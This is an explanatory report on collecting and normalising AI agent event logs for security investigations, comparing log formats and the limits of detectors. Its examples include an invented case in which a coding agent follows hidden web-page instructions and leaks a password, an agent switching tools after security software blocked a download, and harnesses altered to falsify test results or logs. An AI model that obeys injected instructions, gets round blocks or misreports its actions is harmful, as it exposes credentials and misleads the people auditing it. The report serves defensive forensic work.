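# Normalising high-volume AI agent event streams for security investigations

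## What do AI agents record, and what does an investigator need to know?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and move data between systems. When an agent does damage, a security team has to work out what happened from the records of several unrelated systems, each with its own format. Normalising those records means rewriting them with common field names, types, identifiers and time format so that an investigator can search and compare them. Normalising cannot add facts that no system recorded, so the content of the original records matters before their format.

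### An agent run is a loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to use an outside function such as a shell, a database or a web browser. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and one request can take hundreds of tool calls. Many tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools and data.

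Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so a log of full model requests repeats the same text many times. But when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item. An investigator who has only the last prompt of a long run may therefore find no trace of a page the agent read near the start.

An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. An event is one thing that a system recorded, such as a model call, a file read or a login. A trace is the linked record of one piece of work, and a span is one timed step in it. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, each user prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, starts a top-level span, and the model requests and tool calls that follow are its child spans. Each tool call has two child spans of its own,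 one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. A developer who sends three prompts during one run will usually produce three traces, so one run can include several traces.

Security teams collect and search events from all their systems in a SIEM (security information and event management) system. An original record is an event exactly as its source wrote it, and a normalised record is the rewritten version. Correlation means matching records from different systems that belong to the same action or agent run. Evidentiary depth is the ability to trace a summary or finding back to the original records that prove it. A dashboard alert about a leaked password has no evidentiary depth if nobody can trace it to the storage service's original record of the upload.

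### A bug fix that leaks a credential

In an invented case, a developer asks a coding agent on a company laptop to fix the bug in ticket 4127. The agent fetches the ticket through an MCP tool server, then uses the same server to open a web page about the error message. The page contains hidden instructions to run the project's test script and then upload the configuration file to the project's public storage bucket "for diagnosis". The agent runs the script in the laptop's shell. It obtains a storage token under the developer's account and uploads the file, which contains a database password. Then it fixes the bug and reports success. Every step uses access the developer really had, so there may be no single event that looks like an attack.

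The run leaves records in five places.

| Source | What it can hold after this run | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The developer's request, the model's replies, each tool call and its timing | What the test script did internally; who later downloaded the file; anything the software failed to write |
| The tool server | The requests for the ticket and the web page, and the text it returned | The developer's request, the model's replies, and the shell commands, which never pass through this server |
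| The identity provider | The sign-in, the storage token, the account and its permissions | What the holder did with the token; whether that holder was the developer or the agent |
| The operating system | The start of the script and of the upload command, the opening of the configuration file, the network connection | The prompt and the web page that preceded the command; the contents of the encrypted connection |
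| The cloud storage service | The new object, its size, the account and network address behind the upload, any later download | The agent run behind the upload; the reason for it |

Real records often contain less than these. In Claude Code, tracing is off until someone turns it on, and even then the spans omit prompt text, tool inputs and tool outputs by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring data, recommends a similar default because the content is often large and sensitive. With those defaults, the trace of the bug fix would show that a browsing tool and some shell commands ran, and for how long, but not the text of the page or the command that uploaded the file. Even with content turned on, Claude Code writes a tool's output to the trace only when the call succeeds, and by default it cuts the text at 60 KB.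 A hidden instruction near the bottom of a long page could be cut, although a marker and the original length would show that text is missing.

Sometimes the agent's software leaves a step out of its record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, as released and compared its records with a separate log of the traffic between harness and model. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply, so when the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls never ran, but an investigator would still want to know if one was an attempted upload. Only 33 of the study's 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, but nothing in a record showed whether it was one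 of them.

The tool server is the natural place to look for the full text of the web page, particularly if the harness trimmed its own copy, but how much it helps depends on which fields it keeps. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

Identity records vary most with how a company sets its agents up. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) explains that Microsoft gives each agent it manages a directory identity with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. By contrast, when staff call on Claude in a shared channel through Anthropic's Claude Tag, it works under one identity for the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to tell who gave the instruction. The bug-fix agent falls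 between the two because its token leads to a named person, but that person may have been away when the agent acted.

Operating-system records are valuable because the agent's software does not write them. In one test, Dai and colleagues altered a harness so that it changed the output of a failing test to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic also contained the false result. The process log held the test's real exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure), which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, but it held none of the test's output. Some security products depend on the agent for part of what they collect. According to Scalzi, Microsoft's endpoint sensor gathers data through interfaces that the agent's vendor exposes, and inspects network requests when an agent has none. Data from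 those interfaces is probably less independent of the agent than the name "endpoint sensor" suggests.

The storage service is the only one of the five that can confirm the file arrived. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the limits of such a record with a worked case, using records constructed for teaching. A mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway record proves that the email left, but it can't establish who sent it.

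### What the investigator has to establish

Lists of questions for this work overlap a good deal. Nian and colleagues ask what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece that draws on the July 2026 compromise of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, adds the question of what the agent consumed before it acted. For the leaked password, the investigator needs to find out seven things.

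- Who authorised the run? The developer's request covers the bug fix. Whether anyone approved the upload is a separate matter. In Zhao's case, one email has a confirmation from the agent's chat window but no matching permission in the authorisation server's log. If that log is complete, the email broke a policy that required such a permission, whatever the user clicked.
- Which identity acted? The storage log names the developer's account. Tying that account to the agent takes the laptop's process records or the agent's own log.
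- What did the agent read? The investigator needs the ticket and the page as they stood at that moment, since the page's owner can edit it afterwards.
- What did it do? The name of a tool is too little here. "Ran a shell command" fits both the test script and the leak, and only the arguments separate them.
- What led it to act? Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it. The web page may well have influenced the upload without giving any good reason for it. Ordinary traces list steps in order and leave the influence between them for the investigator to infer, for instance with a provenance graph, whose edges say what produced or influenced what.
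- What was affected? The storage log shows whether anyone downloaded the file. If someone did, the database's own login records become part of the case, which takes the investigation outside the original five sources.
- What is missing from the record? For another of Zhao's emails, the server log for the relevant hour disappeared in a storage migration. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable", because a permission absent from the surviving records may still have existed.

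Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant step, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many other events the log contains. Discarding the approval field during conversion does the same harm as never recording it.

An investigation is easier when one record already links several of the facts an investigator needs. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that links a tool call to its session, the step of the agent's plan it served and the permission token that allowed it. An investigator could then search for the calls in a session that used a particular token after the plan changed. In the bug-fix run, that search would lead fairly directly to the upload.

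### Debugging records and evidence

Most agent records exist to help engineers find faults and control costs, and their fields reflect this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover the agent's name and identifier, the conversation, the model and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), but the messages are optional. An engineer can work out why runs have become slow from a sample of events, and loses little if a few are missing, but an investigator may need an event that the sample left out, and may need it to persuade someone with an interest in disputing it.

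Investigators therefore also need a record that someone who does not trust the agent's software can check. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept such a record. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only a log that the framework itself wrote. Cryptographic seals did not solve this. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, and made it omit or invent a message in each of 28 runs. The chain verified every time, because it protects entries from later changes but cannot show whether they were true when the harness wrote them. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents lack even that protection and write a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The hidden instructions in the bug-fix case could also have included a command to overwrite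 the log.

The same study shows that a record can be useful for debugging but unreliable for showing whether it has been altered. Dai and colleagues gave the harness's records to three AI models acting as examiners, which correctly named the software fault in 74 to 91 per cent of the runs. The researchers then altered one item in each of 115 records. One examiner noticed 49 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the clean ones. Another caught 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the clean ones. In the test with rules fixed in advance, a mechanical comparison with the separate outside log found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most and the tests covered only five harnesses, so the rates may not hold for long commercial runs. The reason for the difference should still apply, because an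 examiner with only one record has nothing to compare it with, however carefully they read it.

One logging system can serve both engineers and investigators. OpenTelemetry suggests that production systems store prompts and outputs elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put only a reference in each span. This keeps traces small and fast for engineers, and investigators can still reach the full text. Legal duties to keep logs leave open which records to keep. Zhao points out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic event recording but does not specify which records would prove a given claim.

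### Why stated reasoning is weak proof

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. It is sensible to keep this text, but treating it as the model's motive or as a record of how the model decided goes too far. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* lists "model reasoning" among the things to log and describes it as how the model made its decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information.

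The company running the agent may not have the full text of the model's reasoning. Bolin's examples show that Codex receives a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The summary can omit details that an investigator needs.

Suppose the full text is available, and just before the upload the agent wrote that it would share the configuration file so that maintainers could reproduce the failure. If the record is faithful, it proves that the model produced those words at that point in the run, but not that they are true. The stated reason might have driven the upload. It might also be a plausible explanation for an action that the hidden instructions had already prompted, or wording that the page supplied. Dai and colleagues therefore class an agent's own words as narration, even when an independent log records them. Their AI examiners overstated,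 by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. When the researchers inserted an invented sentence into 14 records and asked one examiner only what had happened, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

The reasoning is still a useful lead. If the agent mentions maintainers and the ticket does not, the investigator knows to search the other material for them. If the bucket's name and the phrase "for diagnosis" appeared in the web page and in nothing else the agent had read before the upload, that would be much stronger evidence of the page's influence than the agent's explanation.

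## Why do raw agent records become too noisy to investigate?

Security teams use the word "noise" for three problems with agent records. The most familiar is volume, when there are more records than analysts can read or a SIEM can cheaply store. A record can also be ambiguous, so that nobody can tell what it means or which agent run it belongs to. The third problem is that a record can lack a field the investigation needs.

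The bug-fix run has all of these problems. The test script may open hundreds of harmless files, which adds volume. The upload appears under the developer's account, which the agent also uses, so it is unclear which of them made it. There is also a gap in the records because the storage log has no field for the agent run.

Deleting records helps only with volume. If the team drops every harmless file read, searches get faster, but the upload is still recorded under a shared account with no run identifier. Deletion can also make the other problems worse. The record of the upload command starting is one of thousands of routine process starts on the laptop, but it helps tie the upload to the agent. A team that filters out process starts to save money may be unable to attribute the upload.

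### From one instruction to thousands of records

One instruction leads to several model calls, which lead to tool calls. The tool calls start programs, and those programs make system calls (requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file). Each step multiplies the number of possible records.

Several studies have counted the early steps for agents in daily use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers' ordinary work. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) counted model calls in Microsoft 365 products. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 runs of GitHub's cloud agents on public software projects. *Codified Context* (2026) covered one software project over 70 days.

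| Agents | Counted per | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex (Zhu and colleagues) | User request | 8.8 model calls, 10.8 tool calls |
| Microsoft 365 Deep Research (Arya and colleagues) | User turn | 9.4 model calls |
| Microsoft 365 Enterprise Chat (Arya and colleagues) | User turn | 2.5 model calls |
| GitHub cloud agents (Richards and colleagues) | Agent run | 45.6 tool calls, about 120 log entries |
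| One project's coding agents (*Codified Context*) | Human prompt | About 6 autonomous turns |

Eight or nine model calls per instruction looks fairly typical for an agent. A separate study of GitHub Copilot, cited by both Arya's and Richards's teams, covered 761 million calls and 95.1 million user turns, or about eight calls per turn. But requests vary widely. In Zhu's data, the median request needed only two tool calls, while one in a hundred needed at least 113. A security team that sizes its storage for the typical request will therefore not have enough for the long ones.

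The number of programs started by each tool call varies much more. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks and counted how many times Linux started a program during each tool call. The median was 3.0 for CAMEL, 51.6 for SWE-agent and 117.2 for MetaGPT. Multiplying these by the 10.8 tool calls in the table gives about 30 to nearly 1,300 program starts for one request. This range is rough because Hong did not test Claude Code or Codex. The framework explained 31 per cent of the variation in the number of processes per run, and the task only about 6 per cent, so a company that changes framework could see its process log grow tenfold while its developers ask for the same work.

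Each program an agent starts opens its own files and network connections. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded system calls while Codex checked a bibliography. In one step, the agent ran a few lines of code to look up seven titles in an online database. Codex's own log recorded this as one action, while the system-level log recorded 35 connections. The researchers had already excluded frequent calls that name no file, host or program, such as memory management. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) staged an attack in which an agent installed a malicious scheduled job. Five interactions with the model produced 165 raw log entries.

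There is no good public measurement of the whole chain in a deployed system. Production studies count model calls and tool calls but not the processes underneath, which have been counted only in laboratory studies. There is also no sound comparison with people doing the same work. Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, said that agents use about 450 per cent more network bandwidth than people for the same task, according to the Japanese outlet @IT (2026). This is a vendor's figure with no method given, and bandwidth is a poor guide to the number of records because one large download may be a single event.

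### The cost of logging every prompt

Because each prompt repeats the one before it, a log of full prompts grows much faster than the conversation. Suppose each turn adds k tokens. The first prompt then has k tokens, the second has 2k, and the last of n turns has nk. The total is

k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2.

For 200 turns of 1,000 tokens, that comes to 20.1 million logged tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. The log holds each piece of text about 100 times on average. Doubling the run to 400 turns would log 80.2 million tokens, about four times as many, because the total grows with the square of the number of turns. The formula leaves out the standing instructions and tool descriptions that open every prompt. If these came to 10,000 tokens, they would add another 2 million over 200 turns.

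The same effect appears in real use. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected sent 54.9 billion tokens to the models, but only 2.34 billion were additions to the conversation, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The true ratio is higher, because the 2.34 billion includes old text that the agents had to resend after the provider's cache expired. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a production session in which the model, at step 261, processed 166,721 tokens of context to write 151 tokens.

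Agents compact their history when it nears the model's limit, so it does not grow indefinitely. The same study examined 3,170 compactions in a day's traffic from a deployed coding agent, and 99 per cent of them cut the context by more than 70 per cent. If the 200-turn run compacted its history to almost nothing every 50 turns, the log would hold about 5.1 million tokens instead of 20.1 million. That is still 25 times the new text. In Zhu's data, though, fewer than one session in ten compacted at all.

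This repetition mainly affects companies that capture whole model requests, such as at a gateway between the agent and the model. The session logs that Claude Code and Codex write by default list messages, tool calls and results as separate events, so they should avoid most of it. Full requests are still useful because they are the most direct evidence of which text the model had in its context at a given step. In the bug-fix case, investigators could use them to check whether the hidden instructions were still in context when the agent uploaded the file.

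### Retries, polling, fragments and copies

Failed calls add many records in some frameworks and few in others. In Hong's tests, SWE-agent had a median of 181.5 tool errors per run and MetaGPT had 118, while most of the other frameworks had fewer than ten. Some of these errors are repeats. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, monitored a research agent that kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments after receiving an error each time.

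Other retries carry information an investigator would want. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), from the security company Sophos, describes Codex trying to download a Python installer on a customer's Windows machine. Sophos's software blocked the agent's download tool. The agent tried several variations, then switched to a second tool, which the software also blocked. A filter that collapsed these attempts into "download failed" would hide the change of method.

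Polling means checking repeatedly whether something has finished. Codex has a tool for this, which can also send input to a running command or interrupt it. The tool accounted for about a quarter of the Codex tool calls that Zhu and colleagues could time (61,000 of 253,000). A poll often adds only about 40 tokens of output to the conversation, but it requires another model call, and the median Codex call re-reads more than 115,000 tokens of context. A system that logs full prompts records the context again with each call, so a few minutes of waiting for a test suite can take up more log space than the bug fix.

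Streaming breaks one message into many records. Models send their replies piece by piece, and a log that stores the pieces as they arrive has no single entry containing the whole reply. The GitHub logs that Richards and colleagues collected are in this form, which is partly why they contain 28.5 million tool calls among 75.6 million entries. A text search for the storage bucket's name also finds nothing if the name is split across two pieces. Tools that capture network traffic have to reassemble the pieces and can lose some. Bao and colleagues cap each captured piece at roughly 128 KiB and mark a message as incomplete when bytes are missing.

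The same action also leaves records at several layers. In the bug-fix case, a single upload leaves five records across the agent's log, the laptop and the storage service, so an analyst who counts matching lines could report five uploads. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent followed hidden instructions and sent a password file to an outside server. Their software merged 521 events into 37, which suggests that much of the raw volume was detail about a small number of actions. But records from different layers can disagree, and the disagreement is evidence, so matching similar lines isn't enough to remove duplicates safely.

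Agent software also makes model calls not directly related to the task, such as safety checks and tests for endless loops. These seem to add little volume. The production traces in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* contain 2,684 of them, excluding compactions, across 35,037 sessions. The bigger problem is that an investigator can mistake a safety check's text about a suspicious upload for the agent's own reasoning.

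### Records with no clear meaning or owner

Ordinary agent behaviour can look like an attack. Over seven days in June 2026, Sophos looked at which of its blocking rules fired on activity that AI coding agents had started. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2 per cent of the hits when counted per machine. The most common of these rules fires when a process decrypts stored browser passwords, which a popular add-on for coding agents does to automate a browser. Sophos considers its example almost certainly benign but thinks the rule was right to fire. These are a vendor's figures from its own customers, and without the total number of agents we can't tell from them how often this happens. But they do show that an analyst can no longer tell a helpful agent from an intruder by the process record alone, and also needs the request that came before the command.

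Records from different products may also use the same word for different things. The input token count in Claude Code's logs excludes text read from the cache, while the total in Codex's logs includes it. Since cached text makes up nearly all of a typical prompt, an analyst comparing the raw fields could conclude that one agent had read a hundred times as much as the other. Similarly, "session" means a whole conversation with many requests in Zhu and colleagues' data, but on GitHub's platform it means one execution of the agent, which this report calls an agent run.

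It is harder to establish who owns a run when many runs share an account. Of the 554,496 GitHub workflow runs that Richards and colleagues collected, 98.8 per cent ran under a single account, that of GitHub's Copilot agent, so the account name identifies only the product. GitHub's records also link each workflow to a session and a user, which makes it possible to tell the runs apart. If a storage log kept only the account name, investigators could not separate those half a million runs. The security vendor Elastic points out that commands from a hijacked worker program may also appear under a legitimate service account.

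Short-lived sandboxes also make process numbers unreliable for telling runs apart. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent runs its tools, and GitHub creates a new one for every run. Process numbers restart in each sandbox, so process 412 in one is unrelated to process 412 in the next, and investigators can't inspect a sandbox once the platform has deleted it. The Hugging Face intrusion, with about 17,600 reconstructed actions, ran through a swarm of such sandboxes. According to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), coding agents commonly get a separate container for each request, whereas web-search agents share one container among several simultaneous requests. A container name in a log is therefore good evidence of which run an event belongs to for coding agents, but weak evidence for web-search agents.

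When agents work in parallel, timing is also no longer a reliable way to trace events to their source. Zheng and colleagues monitored six coding agents on one project and still had 3,153 events after their software had merged related ones. Some agents blocked each other by locking the same files, which caused more retries. If two agents run the same test command within a second of each other, an investigator can't tell from the time of a file read which agent caused it. Long pauses cause a similar problem. The median coding session in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* was active for only 20 per cent of its lifetime, so a time window wide enough to cover one run will usually include parts of others.

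Matching on content also has limits. In the same study, a deployed question-answering agent made 373,678 web searches in 24 hours, and 67.3 per cent of them used a query that appeared in more than one session. A proxy log line containing only the search text would therefore often match several sessions.

### Fields that no filter can restore

An investigator may be able to clarify an ambiguous record by comparing it with another. A gap between records is worse, because the connecting fact may not be recorded anywhere. In an example from Bao and colleagues, an agent wrote a script and an entry scheduling it to run every hour. Later the system's scheduler, which the agent had not started, opened a shell that connected to the attacker. The records of that shell and connection can be complete and accurate without linking either to the agent. The researchers solved this by labelling each file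 when the agent wrote it and passing the label on to any process that later opened or ran the file. If labels spread too far, they could cause dependency explosion, where almost everything appears to depend on almost everything else. The researchers have not yet measured how often labels spread too far.

Large companies' own data has simpler gaps. Of the 104 million model calls in Arya and colleagues' trace of Microsoft's chat product, only 75.2 million had a valid session identifier. The researchers left the other 28 per cent out of their session-level analysis. That is reasonable for estimating averages, but an investigator can't do the same because the call that matters may be among those left out. In the GitHub data, the model name is missing for 25.3 per cent of runs, which would hamper anyone trying to find every run that used a model with a known weakness.

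Event counts can also be incomplete. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific tasks, warns that its call counters record only the responses that came back, so they may miss failed requests and retries. One system's records can therefore contain too many retries to review easily while another's omit them, so a low event count is weak evidence that an agent did little.

### What volume does to alerts

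Nobody can read a million records a day, so security teams rely on detectors to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose a company's agents generate a million events a day, ten of them malicious. A million events is roughly 8,000 runs at the GitHub rate of about 120 log entries per run. Suppose also that the detector flags 99 per cent of malicious events (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

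- True alerts: 99 per cent of 10, or 9.9.
- False alerts: 0.1 per cent of 999,990, or about 1,000.

About one alert in a hundred is real. At five minutes each, the alerts would take 84 hours to check, more than ten analysts can do in a working day. Perfect recall would add only one true alert every ten days. Reducing false positives would help much more, but the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before half of the alerts were real.

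The number of false alerts rises and falls in proportion to the number of events. If the company starts recording every harmless action at a second layer and runs the detector on both, it can expect about 2,000 false alerts a day. Some vendors sell products to reduce volume. Help Net Security's *Securonix enhances Unified Defense SIEM with AI agent detection* relays Securonix's claim that routing less important data to cheaper storage can cut SIEM data costs by 30 to 50 per cent. That figure is about costs, but even if it meant the detector had half as many events to examine as it does now, about 500 false alerts a day would remain.

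Some companies report far fewer alerts than this arithmetic would suggest. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes a Salesforce system that reduces 1.8 million agent prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts by looking for unusual agent behaviour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' runs over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests. The companies' own figures show that a low alert rate is achievable, but a detector can also reach one by missing attacks, and neither company's figures include a full count of what went unnoticed. OpenAI's monitor did flag every case that employees had reported separately, which is some reassurance about the kinds of misbehaviour that employees notice.

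Small tests can't settle the question either. Bühler and colleagues' security rules raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 6 per cent of runs. In the arithmetic above, differences of a fraction of one per cent change the outcome.

Judging whole runs instead of single events would probably help more than a modest cut in volume. If the million events came from 8,000 runs and all ten malicious events belonged to one of them, a detector with the same error rates would produce about eight false alerts a day and would very likely catch the malicious run. The error rates might not stay the same, because a long run contains more harmless oddities that could trigger an alert. This approach also requires knowing which run each event belongs to, but process and storage logs usually have no field for that.

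## What common format can agent events be converted into?

In the bug-fix case, the agent's log lists a tool call, the laptop's log lists a process, and the storage log lists a request from an account. A common format puts the time, account, action and result of all three in the same fields, so that one search covers every source. The published candidates are OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI; the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open format for security events; the Agent Event schema in Microsoft Sentinel, a SIEM; and the Agent Audit Trail, a draft that one author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. None has standard fields for everything the investigator of the leaked password needs. A company that adopts one will have to add some fields of its own and keep the original records.

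### Converting a record step by step

Engineers call the software that rewrites records a parser, although splitting up the text is only its first job.

1. Split the record into named values. One pass may not be enough, because a tool call's parameters often arrive as a single string with more structured data inside.
2. Choose an event class, which is a type of event with its own set of fields, such as a login or a process start. The choice limits what the normalised record can hold. The upload could be a tool call, a process start or the creation of a stored object, depending on which system recorded it.
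3. Map each field by its meaning, since matching names can mislead. Unlike Claude Code's input token count, OpenTelemetry's includes text that the model provider read from or wrote to its cache. If Claude Code reports 400 input tokens, 115,000 read from the cache and 1,600 written to it, the correct OpenTelemetry value is 117,000. A parser that copies the field with the matching name writes 400.
4. Convert types and times. If a duration arrives as text, "2140" sorts before "315" and nobody can add it up. Times should all be in one zone, normally UTC, with a note of the source's precision. A log that counts whole seconds can't show which of two events in the same second came first.
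5. Resolve identities. The storage log may give an account number where the agent's log gives an email address. The parser looks up both in the company directory, as it stood on the day of the event, and adds one identifier for the person. This establishes whose account the event used, which may not be who acted.
6. Validate the result by checking that required fields are present and that values have the right type. Records that fail should go to a separate store where an engineer can examine them, because a parser that drops them creates a gap nobody will notice.
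7. Keep the original record, the fields that had no place in the common format, and the version of the mapping.

This work can now be partly automated. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents inspected a framework, planned how to map its operations to the conventions and wrote the code. The agents then ran Weaver, a tool that checks a program's telemetry against the official definitions, and engineers reviewed the plan and the code. A check like Weaver's finds missing and misspelt fields but can't detect a wrong value in the right form, so it would accept the 400 tokens in step 3.

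The mapping version matters because parsers change. According to Google Cloud's *Change log for OCSF*, Google's OCSF parser gained support for a type of detection event in September 2025 and later began copying a raw-data field that it had not mapped before. Two identical source records can therefore be converted differently if one arrived before an update and the other after it. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a reference generated from the schema's 1.9.0 development version, includes an object for recording which mapping a parser used. Without that information, an investigator might mistake a change in the parser for a change in the agent's behaviour.

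### Elastic's pipeline for Claude Code and Cowork

Elastic's own security team collects events from Claude Code and from Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, which can read files, run code in a sandbox and use services such as Slack. According to Niemi, in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, both products send the same five event types:

- `user_prompt`: what the user asked for.
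- `api_request`: a model call, with the model, cost, token counts and response time.
- `api_error`: a failed model call, with the error message and status code.
- `tool_decision`: whether a tool call received automatic approval or the user's approval.
- `tool_result`: the tool, any MCP server involved, whether the call succeeded and how long it took.

Every event also includes the user's email address, the organisation and three identifiers. `session.id` groups the events of one session, `prompt.id` groups those that follow one instruction, and `event.sequence` gives their order. A parser should keep all three because they are the most direct way to reassemble an agent's own events.

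Claude Code's events, much like its traces, omit prompts and tool arguments by default, and two further settings restore them. Cowork, which administrators configure centrally, sends full details automatically. A company that keeps these defaults will therefore see commands from Cowork and blanks from Claude Code in the same search results. The common format should mark those blanks as redacted so that analysts don't take them as proof that a call had no arguments.

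The team's collector receives the events, checks an access token, labels each event by product and writes it to Elasticsearch, Elastic's search database. By default, Elasticsearch stores the incoming values as exact-match text, which analysts can filter but not sum. The team therefore declared costs, durations and token counts as numbers, and success as true or false. A second step unpacks the tool parameters into a separate field and keeps the original string, so an unpacking error does not destroy the evidence.

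Companies can also send events straight to Elastic's managed cloud service, without running their own collector. The sender must then attach the product label. Otherwise, the events go to a general store where none of these conversions apply, and a search of the converted fields would miss them without returning an error.

The result is tidy but specific to Anthropic's products. The fields have names such as `cost_usd` and `tool_parameters`, and Niemi lists moving commands and tool names into their own fields as future work. Codex's records would need a separate mapping before one search could cover both agents. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means.

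### Four formats compared

| Format | Purpose | Key fields | Status | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions | Monitoring speed, cost and faults | Operation, provider, model, agent, conversation, tokens | In development, with no release by late August 2026 | Prompts and outputs are optional; no field for approval |
| OCSF with its AI profile | Security events from any product | Event class, activity, time, actor, device; AI model and message context | Version 1.8.0, March 2026 | The AI profile has only two attributes; OWASP's mapping leaves much outside the standard fields |
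| Microsoft Sentinel's Agent Event schema | Searching events from many agent platforms in Sentinel | Source and target agent, user, session, tool, model | Version 0.1.0 | No fixed event types; no field for tool arguments or approval |
| Agent Audit Trail | Audit and legal record-keeping | Agent, session, action type, outcome, when the recorder wrote the record | Individual draft, expires February 2027 | Holds fingerprints of inputs and outputs, not the text |

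#### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry's conventions describe an agent's work in the most detail. They name operations such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and require every span for creating or invoking an agent to record the operation and the model provider. Investigators can't always rely on the provider field, because many services copy OpenAI's interface and the recording software may write `openai` when the call went to another company's model.

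Sources disagree about whether these conventions became stable in 2026. OpenTelemetry's specification gives their status as "Development" and refers to a stable version as still to come, but Business Tech Navigator reported that OpenTelemetry had released a stable specification in a new repository. The conventions did move to a separate repository, according to a notice on the old site, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. However, OpenTelemetry's page for that repository lists no releases and has "TODO" where the schema's address should be. Wang found the same status and still no official release on 21 August. In October, Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, from a Chinese-language series on monitoring agents, also described the conventions as unfinished. They are nonetheless widely used, so a parser has to handle them in their current form.

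A parser has to recognise several versions of the conventions at once. Greptime (2026) lists changes in each release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, but the project's guidance is that existing software should keep sending the old names unless someone opts in to the new ones. A company's logs can therefore contain both names on the same day, and a search for one will miss records that use the other. Version 1.37 also changed how spans store conversations. According to Greptime, the earlier practice of writing one event per message produced many small events in long conversations, which were hard to search. The newer field holds the chat history sent to the model, so turning content on brings back the repeated text of full-prompt logging.

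Software that advertises support for the conventions may also fail to follow them. Groves (2026) reviewed a range of libraries in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* and found that Spring AI sent every value as text, while adapters from Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard names with their own. OpenLIT recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span, so a search for tool spans would find none. Groves also ranked the libraries, but calls the ranking personal. The review dates from May 2026, so some of these faults may have been fixed. The advice to inspect the records a library actually sends still holds, particularly because mismatched names show up on a dashboard as zeros with no error.

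#### OCSF and OWASP's mapping

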